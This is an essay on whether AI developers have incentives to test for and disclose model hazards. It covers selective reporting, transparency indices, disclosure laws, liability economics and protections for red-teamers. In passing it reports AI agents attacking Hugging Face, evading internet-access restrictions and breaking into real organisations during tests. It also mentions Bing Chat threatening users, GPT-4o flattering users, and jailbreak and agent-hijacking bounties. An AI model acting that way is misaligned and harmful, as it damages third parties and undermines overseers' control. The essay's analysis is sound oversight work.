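The published score is a real result from a sound test, but the reader doesn't know about the other four. The developer may not have intended to deceive anyone. Its staff might look for a faulty tool whenever a score is alarmingly high, find one, and discard the run, but accept every low score without checking.

Publishing only some test results can also mislead readers. If a model crosses the alarm level on 3 of 20 tests and the developer publishes only the other 17, the published results are accurate but give the false impression that the model never crossed it.

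Developers can also choose how to summarise a result. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts to predict how RNA sequences would perform. Anthropic reported both that the model's overall performance beat the 90th percentile of the human participants and that one attempt beat the best participant. The model would have looked like a strong specialist if Anthropic had published only the first result, and superhuman if it had published only the second.

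Small changes to a test can reverse a ranking. On Anthropic's original version of a virology exam, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and Opus 5 scored 0.59. After Anthropic updated the exam, they scored 0.59 and 0.55. Anthropic published both sets of scores and doesn't consider the differences meaningful. A reader who saw only one set might have concluded that one of the models knew more about viruses.

Developers can also drop tests from one card to the next. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. Dropping a test that no longer distinguishes between models is reasonable, but it removes high scores that might have worried readers. Readers can allow for this only if the developer mentions the change, as Anthropic did.

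Medical researchers reduce this problem by registering a trial's methods and main outcome before it starts. AI developers could similarly list their tests in advance, then explain any changes. At a minimum, they could state how many versions, runs and tests there were, so that readers know how much the published results leave out.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) measured how much 13 companies disclose. Each company earned one point for every indicator it satisfied. Of the 100 indicators, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use afterwards. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond with corrections or new information, which raised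 their scores by almost 10 points on average.

The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle.

Five indicators cover risks, and the companies earned only 32% of the available points on them. The table shows how many of the 13 disclosed each kind of information about their models' capabilities, risks and safeguards:

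| | Capabilities | Risks | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of those the company worked on or considered | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Test results | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the tests | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Most companies named the risks they had considered, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests. By contrast, every company except Midjourney published capability test results, which can help sell a model. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its capability tests.

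The nine of the 13 companies that didn't earn the point may still have tested for risks, because a company that tested its model before release but published the results a month later would not have earned it. The index measures disclosure, not safety or the quality of the tests, so IBM's score doesn't show that its tests would catch a dangerous capability. Total scores are a poor guide to what companies disclose about risks, because they also cover topics such as water use and how staff are organised. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, each earned 60% of the points for risks but none for computing power.

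Published information can also be hard to find. For six companies that did not submit reports, Wan and colleagues searched public documents themselves and had an AI agent do the same. The agent found information that the researchers had overlooked on an average of 13 indicators per company. It also returned irrelevant material, so people still had to check its work. A customer or journalist with less time to search would probably miss more than the researchers did.

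*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that the average score rose from 37 in the first edition, in October 2023, to 58 in the second, about six months later. The first edition scored 10 companies and the second scored 14, on the same 100 indicators. Part of the rise came from a change in method, which makes it harder to interpret. For the second edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and these included new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

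The average then fell by 17 points in 2025, but this doesn't measure how much less companies disclosed, because the team had changed the indicators. Only 9 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made several of the others stricter. Two other changes are better evidence that some companies became less open. AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74%.

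The most recent edition, published in December 2025, covers the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3. It therefore provides little information about the system cards of late 2026.

### What the law requires

Laws now require developers of the most capable models to disclose some of this information. Companies can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

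| | Public | Officials only | What developers may remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Summaries of the safety framework and of the report on each model, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks | The full framework and model reports | Details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information |
| SB 53 | The safety framework, and a report on each new model that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Summaries of assessments of risks from internal use, and incident reports | Trade secrets and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
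| RAISE Act | The safety framework | Incident reports | Similar details to those in California |

SB 53's fullest requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. When such a company removes something from a published document, it must describe the kind of information removed and the reason, as far as its grounds for secrecy allow. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years.

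These laws require developers to publish much less than a reader needs to check a claim. SB 53 requires a summary of the results but not the number of runs, the computing budget or the scores of every version. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover an extreme case of selective reporting. But to prove such a case, the state would need to know about the results the company left out.

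Companies that follow the code give EU officials randomly chosen examples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection prevents a company from sending only the examples that make its model look safe. The public doesn't have a right to see these examples.

### The case for withholding

Some details are dangerous to publish. One test in the Mythos 5.1 card measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that would get past the checks of companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met all five of the test's criteria for one of ten dangerous pathogens. Anthropic could publish that result safely, but the prompts and designs might help someone get past those checks. Wan and colleagues gave a point for reproducibility only if a company released its code and prompts, so a company could lose that point by withholding dangerous material.

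Publishing a test can also ruin it, because the answers may end up in a model's training data. For two of its biology tests, Anthropic used unpublished sequences from the company Dyno Therapeutics, so it is highly confident that the model had not seen the answers in training.

Companies also have trade secrets to protect. Anthropic's measures of how much AI speeds up its research could show a rival which uses of AI are worth copying. Companies may stay silent for less admirable reasons too, such as to avoid lawsuits.

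Developers have good reasons to withhold only some of the information a reader needs. An attacker learns almost nothing from the number of times a developer ran a test, which version it used or what result would have changed its conclusion. Eight of the 13 companies in the index even disclosed how they protect their models' weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason not to disclose other information. Wan and colleagues believe that companies can give this level of detail with little or no loss of security.

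### Reporting to trusted recipients

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for developers to share information that is too sensitive to publish but too important to keep inside one company. Developers would give governments details of their current and planned training runs and of how they expect people to use their models. Governments, independent experts and other developers would all receive test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, descriptions of safeguards, and reports of incidents, including near misses.

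Developers would receive information from the others only if they contributed their own, which would give them a reason to take part. If one lab found that a certain kind of training brought out a hidden ability in biology, its rivals could check their own models before release. But a company that refused to join would miss these warnings, even though it might need them most.

The two sets of information also overlap. A new way to make a model follow instructions is both a safeguard and a commercial advantage, so a company might have good reason not to share it with competitors. Kolt and colleagues did not specify exactly where one set ends and the other begins. They also acknowledged that governments would need to develop the skills to use the reports. Officials would have to keep the material secure, understand it, have the authority to act on it and remain independent of the companies.

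METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report was a smaller version of this arrangement. METR received confidential material, including an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. These results are similar to the measures that Anthropic later removed from the public version of its August report.

Reporting to officials helps most if it happens early. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes that developers report warning signs before a model reaches a dangerous threshold. A precursory capability is a skill that a more dangerous action requires. Apollo would arrange these skills in zones, from basic abilities to ones just short of the threshold, and have developers report each one as soon as they find it, before releasing the model.

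For example, a developer whose model could exploit software flaws would tell a government body such as AISI, even if the model couldn't yet complete a cyberattack. Officials would protect the information more tightly as models moved closer to the threshold. They would also warn their counterparts abroad, if those bodies could keep the information secure.

Early reports would produce false alarms, because a model can have every skill an attack requires and still fail to combine them. Officials who receive too many false alarms might start to ignore the reports. The zones also work only for dangers whose steps someone has already mapped, so they would not have covered emergent misalignment before researchers discovered it.

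## Why a developer may gain by not looking or not telling

A developer can report a warning sign only if it has looked for one, and looking can cost it money. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied, mostly for ordinary products, when a seller will look for defects and when it will admit the ones it knows about.

### Why silence should reveal bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a hypothetical monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers can see from the size of a box that it holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller may stay silent about the number but may not lie, and buyers can count the apples afterwards. If the seller labels a box "at least six", buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by writing "at least seven". If there is no label,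 they should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains that when there are many sellers, the firm with the best news discloses it, so buyers know that no silent firm has the best news. The firm with the next best news then discloses it to distinguish itself from the firms that are still silent, and so on. Economists call this process unravelling. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) likewise found that buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

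If AI worked this way, disclosure laws would be unnecessary. A developer that published no results on biological weapons would look as bad as one whose model had done alarmingly well on the tests, so every developer with a less alarming result would publish it. But Grossman assumed that buyers know the seller has counted the apples. He also limited this part of his argument to claims that buyers can check easily, such as the weight of a diamond. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world is much harder to check, and so is a developer's claim that its model can't help a novice make a weapon.

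### Why silence often reveals little

Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, dropped the assumption that every firm knows its product's risks. In their analysis, each firm can pay to learn how harmful its product is, and buyers can't tell whether a silent firm found something bad or never looked. Buyers think only somewhat worse of silent firms, because some of those firms have no bad findings to hide.

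Suppose each of 100 developers has a 10% chance of having a hazardous model. Those that test and find no hazard announce it, and all the others stay silent:

| Developers that test | Silent developers | Silent developers with a hazard | Chance that a silent developer has a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 90 | 19 | 10 | 53% |
| 50 | 55 | 10 | 18% |
| 10 | 91 | 10 | 11% |

When only half the developers test, silence raises a buyer's estimate of the danger from 10% to 18%. A silent developer that has found a hazard looks no worse than one that has never tested. Untested developers would like to prove that they aren't hiding anything, but Polinsky and Shavell assume that no private auditor could certify what a firm doesn't know.

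Inconclusive tests similarly make it easier for a developer to hide bad results. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests occasionally produce no clear result. When the seller finds that its product is poor, it stays silent, and buyers can't tell whether the result was bad or inconclusive. Tests of AI models are often inconclusive, for example because the model refused to answer many of the questions.

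Buyers may also be less suspicious than theory assumes. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which one player could reveal information to another or withhold it. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, but many recipients were not sceptical enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. AI customers may never receive such feedback about a model's ability to help with a weapon, because that ability wouldn't show in ordinary use.

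Makers of healthier foods tend to publish nutritional information voluntarily, while makers of less healthy ones often don't, according to studies reviewed in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026). The paper argues that AI companies can be just as selective with benchmark results and model cards, and that mandatory food labels have helped consumers by revealing unfavorable information.

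### How a duty to disclose can reduce testing

Requiring developers to publish whatever they find could discourage them from looking. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) assumed that testing is free and found that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. If silence is legal, buyers assume that a silent seller has tested its product and disliked the result, so the seller may as well publish. If the law makes sellers publish every result, silence shows only that a seller hasn't tested, and the seller can avoid having to publish bad results by not testing.

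A similar problem could arise at an AI company when testing isn't free. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a serious hazard. A reliable test costs 1 unit, and a clean result is worth 3 because it reassures customers. If the developer finds the hazard and admits it, the delay needed to fix it costs 80. Releasing the model with the hazard costs the developer 50 and society as a whole 500.

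| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost to the developer | Expected harm to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't test | 0.1 × 50 | 5.0 | 50 |
| Test, but hide a bad result | 1 + 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 3 | 3.3 | 50 |
| Test, disclose and delay | 1 + 0.1 × 80 − 0.9 × 3 | 6.3 | 0 |

With no rules, the developer does best by testing and hiding a bad result. If a law bans hiding results, not testing costs the developer 5 and testing honestly costs it 6.3, so it stops testing. The expected harm to society is still 50, but now not even the developer knows about the hazard. If the law also requires the test, the developer must test, disclose and delay. This costs it 1.3 more than not testing and prevents 50 units of expected harm.

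Weak enforcement can make things worse by discouraging testing. A developer that has found the hazard saves 30 by hiding it, since release costs 50 and delay costs 80, so it will report the hazard only if the expected fine for hiding it exceeds 30. But once the expected fine exceeds 17, testing and hiding costs more than 5, and the developer stops testing. As a government raises the fine, the developer therefore stops testing before the fine is large enough to make it report a hazard. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) finds the same conflict between testing and honest reporting in a more general analysis, and concludes that the best policy may leave some selective reporting in place.

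Polinsky and Shavell are less pessimistic about disclosure duties, which they found reduce testing but don't end it, because a firm that knows how risky its product is can set a more profitable price. They also found that voluntary disclosure is sometimes better for society, because more firms test, and those with good results publish them.

That second finding may not apply to the worst AI risks. Polinsky and Shavell studied harm to customers, who buy less of a product when they learn that it is dangerous. If a model sold as a coding assistant helped to cause an epidemic, most of the victims would probably not be its customers. News about that risk may therefore barely affect sales, and a test that found no danger would then earn the developer little.

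### Why a duty to test needs a standard

Some lawmakers and lawyers favour a duty to test. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. In a statement for the US Senate, Mackenzie Arnold proposed that Congress require AI developers to identify and test for capabilities that people could misuse. California's SB 53 focuses on disclosure and gives developers much more freedom to choose their tests.

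Such duties can be narrow. Polinsky and Shavell point out that US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is toxic. Regulators can write these rules because they know how brakes and mattresses fail. It is much harder to know how a new AI model will fail.

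A developer could also comply by running a poor test. Suppose a test costs 1 but finds only 20% of hazards, and customers value a clean result just as much because they can't judge the test's quality. If the developer discloses whatever it finds, its expected cost is:

1 + 0.02 × 80 + 0.08 × 50 − 0.98 × 3 ≈ 3.7

This is much less than the 6.3 a reliable test would cost the developer, but the expected harm to society is still 40. The developer would even prefer the poor test to no test, which costs it 5. A company that wanted to stay ignorant might therefore run many tests but give them little compute or time.

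A duty to test therefore works only if someone can judge the tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information and others independently check their safety claims.

### Whether knowledge increases liability

Developers may worry that if they find a hazard, the finding will be used against them in court. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) warned that, without legal protection, companies may have strong reasons to suppress information about risks. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) similarly argues that a developer with no duty to document dangers gains by keeping them out of its files.

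Suppose, in the example, that proof that the developer knew about a hazard would raise its loss from releasing it. If that loss rose from 50 to more than 67, testing and hiding the result would cost the developer more than not testing. A lawyer concerned only with the company's money would then advise it not to test.

But ignorance is a poor defence if a court thinks the company should have known. Under negligence law, a company is liable if it caused harm by failing to take reasonable care. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety practices as strong evidence of negligence. The largest developers now routinely test for dangerous capabilities, so one that didn't might struggle to justify that choice. If skipping the test raised a developer's loss from a released hazard above 63, testing and delaying would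 be cheaper than not testing.

Legal scholars disagree about how much pressure negligence law puts on developers. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that plaintiffs find it harder to win while the norms for reasonable AI safety are still emerging. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that negligence law can still push companies towards stronger testing, as it has in computer security. Anat Lior, another law professor, said that courts don't always need to know how a system works. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone.

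Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, written before OpenAI released GPT-5, argues that knowing about a risk probably adds little to a developer's liability. In its example, a developer runs all the standard tests, but someone then gets around the model's safeguards and uses it for a huge internet scam. The developer would probably not be liable, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. If so, developers have less reason to fear what they might find, but also less reason to fix it. They also have little legal reason to run unusual tests that their competitors don't.

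Strict liability would change the calculation, because a company would pay for any harm its product caused, however careful it had been. If the developer in the example had to pay the full 500, its expected cost would be 50 without testing, 48.3 if it tested and hid a bad result, and still 6.3 if it tested and delayed. The developer would therefore test and delay even without a duty to test or disclose.

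AI companies would rarely bear the full cost of the harm their models cause. Even a large company might be unable to pay for the damage from an epidemic, and victims of smaller harms may not know which model contributed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are spread widely, appear late or are hard to trace.

Lawmakers can also punish concealment itself. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) analysed firms that risk lawsuits if they fail to disclose bad news, and found that a stricter legal environment may be an efficient way to get information to investors, although the threat of lawsuits also leads firms to announce less good news. The workshop participants instead suggested protecting companies that report risks early. Such protection would make it less risky to admit a hazard, but if it were too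 broad, a company could admit the hazard, release the model anyway and escape responsibility for the damage.

### Thresholds, rivals and the pledge to pause

The example depends heavily on the cost of delay. If that cost fell from 80 to below 67, a duty to disclose would no longer end testing. If it fell below 50, the developer would disclose and delay even without a legal duty.

A developer's own safety rules can make it more expensive to discover a dangerous capability. If a model that crosses a capability threshold requires the developer to pay for better security and possibly postpone the release, staff have a reason to hope for a low score. *Expert Survey* (2025) notes that developers can have an incentive to understate a model's capabilities to meet regulatory standards, and that the largest companies may therefore invest too little in finding hidden capabilities.

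However, companies don't always take the cheaper option. OpenAI and Anthropic have both applied stricter safeguards to models without having established that the models needed them. This is evidence against the view that developers always try to stay below their thresholds. It is weaker evidence of what they would do if the safeguards were more expensive or would stop a release.

Competition makes delay riskier for a developer because customers can move to a rival. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* cites an April 2025 report in the Financial Times that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. That month, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o agree with almost anything users told it. Days before the company withdrew the update, an employee boasted that they had never shipped one so quickly for that line of models.

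Shorter testing isn't necessarily worse, since automation lets a company run more tests in a day, but a shorter period leaves less time to design new ones. The Financial Times report is consistent with pressure from competitors, although it doesn't show that anyone wanted to avoid finding a hazard.

Anthropic has changed two promises that could have slowed it down. In 2023, it promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it had a model at the third, ASL-3. Obsolete reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections without fully defining ASL-4. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old policy and did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the revision didn't contain the detailed tests for warning signs that Anthropic had also promised. The company's list of major policy changes didn't highlight the removal of the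 promise, although a marked-up document linked from the same page discussed it.

Anthropic made the larger change in February 2026. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

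Anthropic's policy makes a pause depend on the company's lead over competitors, which is unusually direct evidence that competition affects safety policy. This evidence doesn't show that Anthropic wanted to know less about risks or hide more of them. The same policy introduced regular risk reports, and Anthropic gave METR confidential material to review one of them.

Dropping such a pledge could even encourage a company to look for hazards, because a bad result would no longer force it to stop. But if the company finds a hazard and carries on, it prevents no harm unless the people it warns can protect themselves or make it stop.

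Countries may similarly hesitate to adopt measures that slow AI development if they think others won't, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A company would lose fewer customers if all its competitors had to pause too, so it would have less reason to avoid finding a hazard.

### When danger is good publicity

A frightening result can also help a company. A model that can break into well-defended networks is probably good at ordinary programming too, and investors may care more about that than about the danger. Suppose announcing a hazard brings the developer in the example attention and investment worth 35 units. The net cost of disclosing and delaying falls from 80 to 45, so the developer would rather disclose than hide the hazard. If it can announce hazards without delaying the release, it also has a reason to announce doubtful ones.

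People have accused AI companies for years of exaggerating risks for their own benefit. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and critics called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The journalist Brian Merchant argued in the Los Angeles Times in 2023 that apocalyptic warnings were useful marketing for AI companies. The computer scientist Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review the same year that some large companies were encouraging fears of extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source models.

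Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 shows how hard it is to identify a company's motive for talking about a danger. Obsolete reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company's modelling suggested the model might help someone make a virus like COVID. Anthropic's announcement was more cautious, calling the stricter protections a precaution. A critic could see Kaplan's remark as a boast about the model, and a supporter as a frank warning. Anthropic also paid for the protections, which makes a pure publicity stunt less likely, but a company can sincerely fear a danger and still benefit from talking about it.

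Developers have more incentive to exaggerate a warning when it also advertises their product. Saying that a model finds security flaws that experts miss may attract customers, unlike saying that it ignores instructions and deletes customers' files. Readers should therefore be more suspicious of exaggeration when a company describes a dangerous capability, and of silence when the problem is a bad propensity or a weak safeguard. Claims about capabilities deserve more trust when external evaluators have confirmed them.

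Companies can play down the same risks when they talk to lawmakers. Casper and colleagues describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation by insisting on more evidence, and argue that AI companies have the same incentive. They criticise a 2024 article, which called for strong evidence before governments adopt far-reaching AI policies, for not disclosing the industry affiliations of 5 of its 17 authors. The article was later updated to note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them.

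Those affiliations are a reason to check the argument, but they don't make it wrong. Two Princeton researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, have also argued against acting on speculative estimates of AI risk, saying there are no past data to calibrate them against.

### What costly disclosures reveal about motive

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped valuable work for safety reasons in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI paused more work in September after another agent got around restrictions on internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training tasks for several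 weeks.

The companies also published embarrassing information. OpenAI released a technical report on the Hugging Face attack and let METR and Redwood Research investigate it. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during faulty tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

Microsoft had been much less open about a milder problem in 2023, when its Bing Chat assistant threatened some users. Casper and colleagues note that the company never published a report on the causes, and they attribute this to its interest in good public relations. Microsoft's incentives make this explanation plausible, but they cite no internal evidence for it.

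The 2026 disclosures show that AI companies sometimes disclose incidents even when doing so causes them serious harm. They are weaker evidence of what the companies would do if they could safely stay silent. Hugging Face had reported the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. By then, OpenAI risked someone else identifying its agents first. Anthropic's disclosure came two weeks after Hugging Face's, when developers had good reason to expect questions about their own tests.

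The public record also makes companies look more candid than they are, because it includes the hazards they disclosed but not the ones they hid.

Developers can also benefit from being open about risks. Business customers may demand evidence of safety before they trust a model with their data. Wan and colleagues found that companies focused on business customers were consistently more transparent than other companies, although this might partly reflect differences in what they build. In the worked example, a clean result is worth 3 units to the developer. If it were worth more than about 4.4, the developer would keep testing even under a duty to disclose. Wan and colleagues also suggest that the largest developers want to avoid a very low transparency score but have little incentive to earn a very high one.

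Reputation matters most for a company that expects to need people's trust again. Admitting a small problem may make it easier to convince customers and officials that its next model is safe. If a leak reveals that the company hid the problem, they may doubt its other results too.

Insurance can also encourage candour, because an insurer may charge less for good safety practices and refuse a claim if the developer concealed a known danger. But an insured developer bears less of the cost of an accident, so it may take less care. It may also spend its money on controls that impress the insurer instead of on a difficult search for new hazards.

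People can also avoid bad news without deciding to. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points to the human tendency to "wear blinders" to see oneself as doing good. An engineer who believes a model is safe may sincerely regard another week of testing as a waste of time, especially if the launch date is close. A hazard could then go unnoticed, just as if the company had decided not to look.

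A company's internal decisions would provide better evidence of its motives. An embedded evaluator could ask which tests staff had proposed, which ones managers had rejected, and why. The answers would help distinguish a company that rejected tests mainly because they were slow or unreliable from one that rejected them because of what they might find.

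## What happens to the people who find and report problems

If a developer doesn't look for a hazard, or hides one, the public may learn of it only because someone else takes a personal risk. That person might be a researcher with an ordinary user account, an evaluator the developer has invited, or one of its employees.

### Independent researchers

Testing a chatbot for dangerous behaviour often means breaking its developer's rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of seven developers and found that leading companies' terms of service banned much of this work, including jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards. The companies wrote these rules to deter criminals, but the rules also apply to researchers who plan to report any flaws they find.

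A company can enforce its rules by closing a researcher's account. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most details to protect the people involved, so their paper doesn't show how common such suspensions were. In one case they described, an artist investigated what he called Midjourney's "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning, and its bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open another. Only three of the seven companies they examined appeared to have an appeals process.

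The fear of losing access may do more damage than the bans themselves, because researchers often need the same account for other work. Longpre and colleagues report that some choose to study milder attacks or share their findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal discussions among people who had gone ahead with safety research, so it leaves out anyone too worried to start. In a talk on the proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that researchers may fear losing the chance to work at the companies they test.

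Researchers also face some legal risk. In the US, a company could sue them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a copyright law that forbids getting around technical locks. It is unclear how far these laws apply to a cleverly worded prompt. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. The policy also may not cover all AI research, according to a HackerOne lawyer quoted in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. HackerOne runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws.

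### Legal and technical safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues want developers to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company agrees not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules, such as reporting a flaw promptly and keeping the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, it agrees to make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, and to restore any it suspends by mistake.

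Researchers need companies to promise both not to sue them and not to close their accounts over their research. A researcher who has only the first promise can't finish her study if an automated system closes her account after 200 questions about nerve agents. If the company protects only her account, it can still sue her. Neither promise protects her from criminal law, under which generating certain images can be illegal even as part of a test.

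Criminals could pose as researchers to exploit these promises. This is less of a problem for the legal promise, because a court can look at what someone did and deny protection to anyone who broke the rules. The technical promise is harder to keep safely, because the company has to decide whether to block an account while the prompts are still arriving. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities and non-profits vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Vetting makes most sense for the most dangerous subjects, but it could exclude capable people who don't belong to a trusted institution.

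OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the 2024 paper, although the exact scope remained unclear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers and to support them if someone else takes legal action against them.

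What happens to people who report problems depends heavily on who decides whether they acted in good faith. In the rules for its main bug bounty, Anthropic reserves "final and sole discretion", a condition that Longpre and colleagues had criticised in 2024. By contrast, HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* directs both sides in a dispute over security research to common practice in the field.

These changes mostly concern lawsuits, but researchers can still lose their accounts. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* describes a user who claimed that OpenAI had banned him after he used its coding tool to study the software in Samsung televisions. An OpenAI engineer called such blocks largely accidental and said the company was fixing the problem. The user's account is unconfirmed, and he was not testing the model, but an automated system could also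 block a safety researcher by mistake.

Companies have also begun to pay for some safety findings. In August 2024, no company had a formal programme that paid independent researchers for safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic now pays for universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any request. OpenAI offers up to $50,000 for one that defeats its biology safeguards, but only in a private programme, according to its *Bio Bug Bounty*.

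In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a broader public programme that covers harmful actions by its agents. It excludes jailbreaks, and it accepts attacks in which hidden text hijacks a user's agent only if they work at least half the time. An attack that works one time in ten would not qualify, although someone who tried it on 1,000 people's agents could expect to hijack about 100. OpenAI may pay for flaws outside the programme's listed categories if specific steps would fix them. A researcher who discovers that a model has gained a dangerous skill may have no such fix to suggest.

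### Evaluators who depend on the developer

An invited evaluator has permission to test, but the developer usually decides whom to invite and whether to invite them again. Financial auditors have a similar conflict of interest, because the company whose accounts they check also pays them. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. Congress then banned auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, put independent directors in charge of hiring auditors, and created a body to inspect their work.

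AI evaluators have no comparable system, and they are easier to drop than auditors. A listed US company that dismisses its auditor must announce the change and find another, but an AI developer can often stop inviting an evaluator, and the public may never know.

Funding can compromise transparency, as it did with the benchmark FrontierMath. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to most of its problems and answers. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model, so readers of the first results didn't know that OpenAI had paid for the test. Epoch said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that it should have negotiated harder for permission to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, and the arrangement doesn't show that the score was wrong.

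An evaluator can depend on a developer without taking its money. METR doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, but it needs their permission to see their systems, and it considered future access when it edited its report on the Hugging Face attack.

The AI Evaluator Forum wants to ban AI companies from owning or governing the evaluators they host, and from paying them according to what they find. It also wants evaluators to have no other significant business with those companies. Anthropic's planned partnership with Faculty could fail to meet the last condition, because Faculty's parent company, Accenture, announced a large commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025.

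Even if payment tied to findings were banned, an evaluator could still lose the next contract over an unflattering report. The forum therefore also calls for funding that continues after such a report, and for protection against retaliatory lawsuits.

A more radical remedy is to have a third party assign evaluators and pay them from a common fund. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this on pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Some factories chose and paid their auditors as usual. Others got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that someone might recheck their readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

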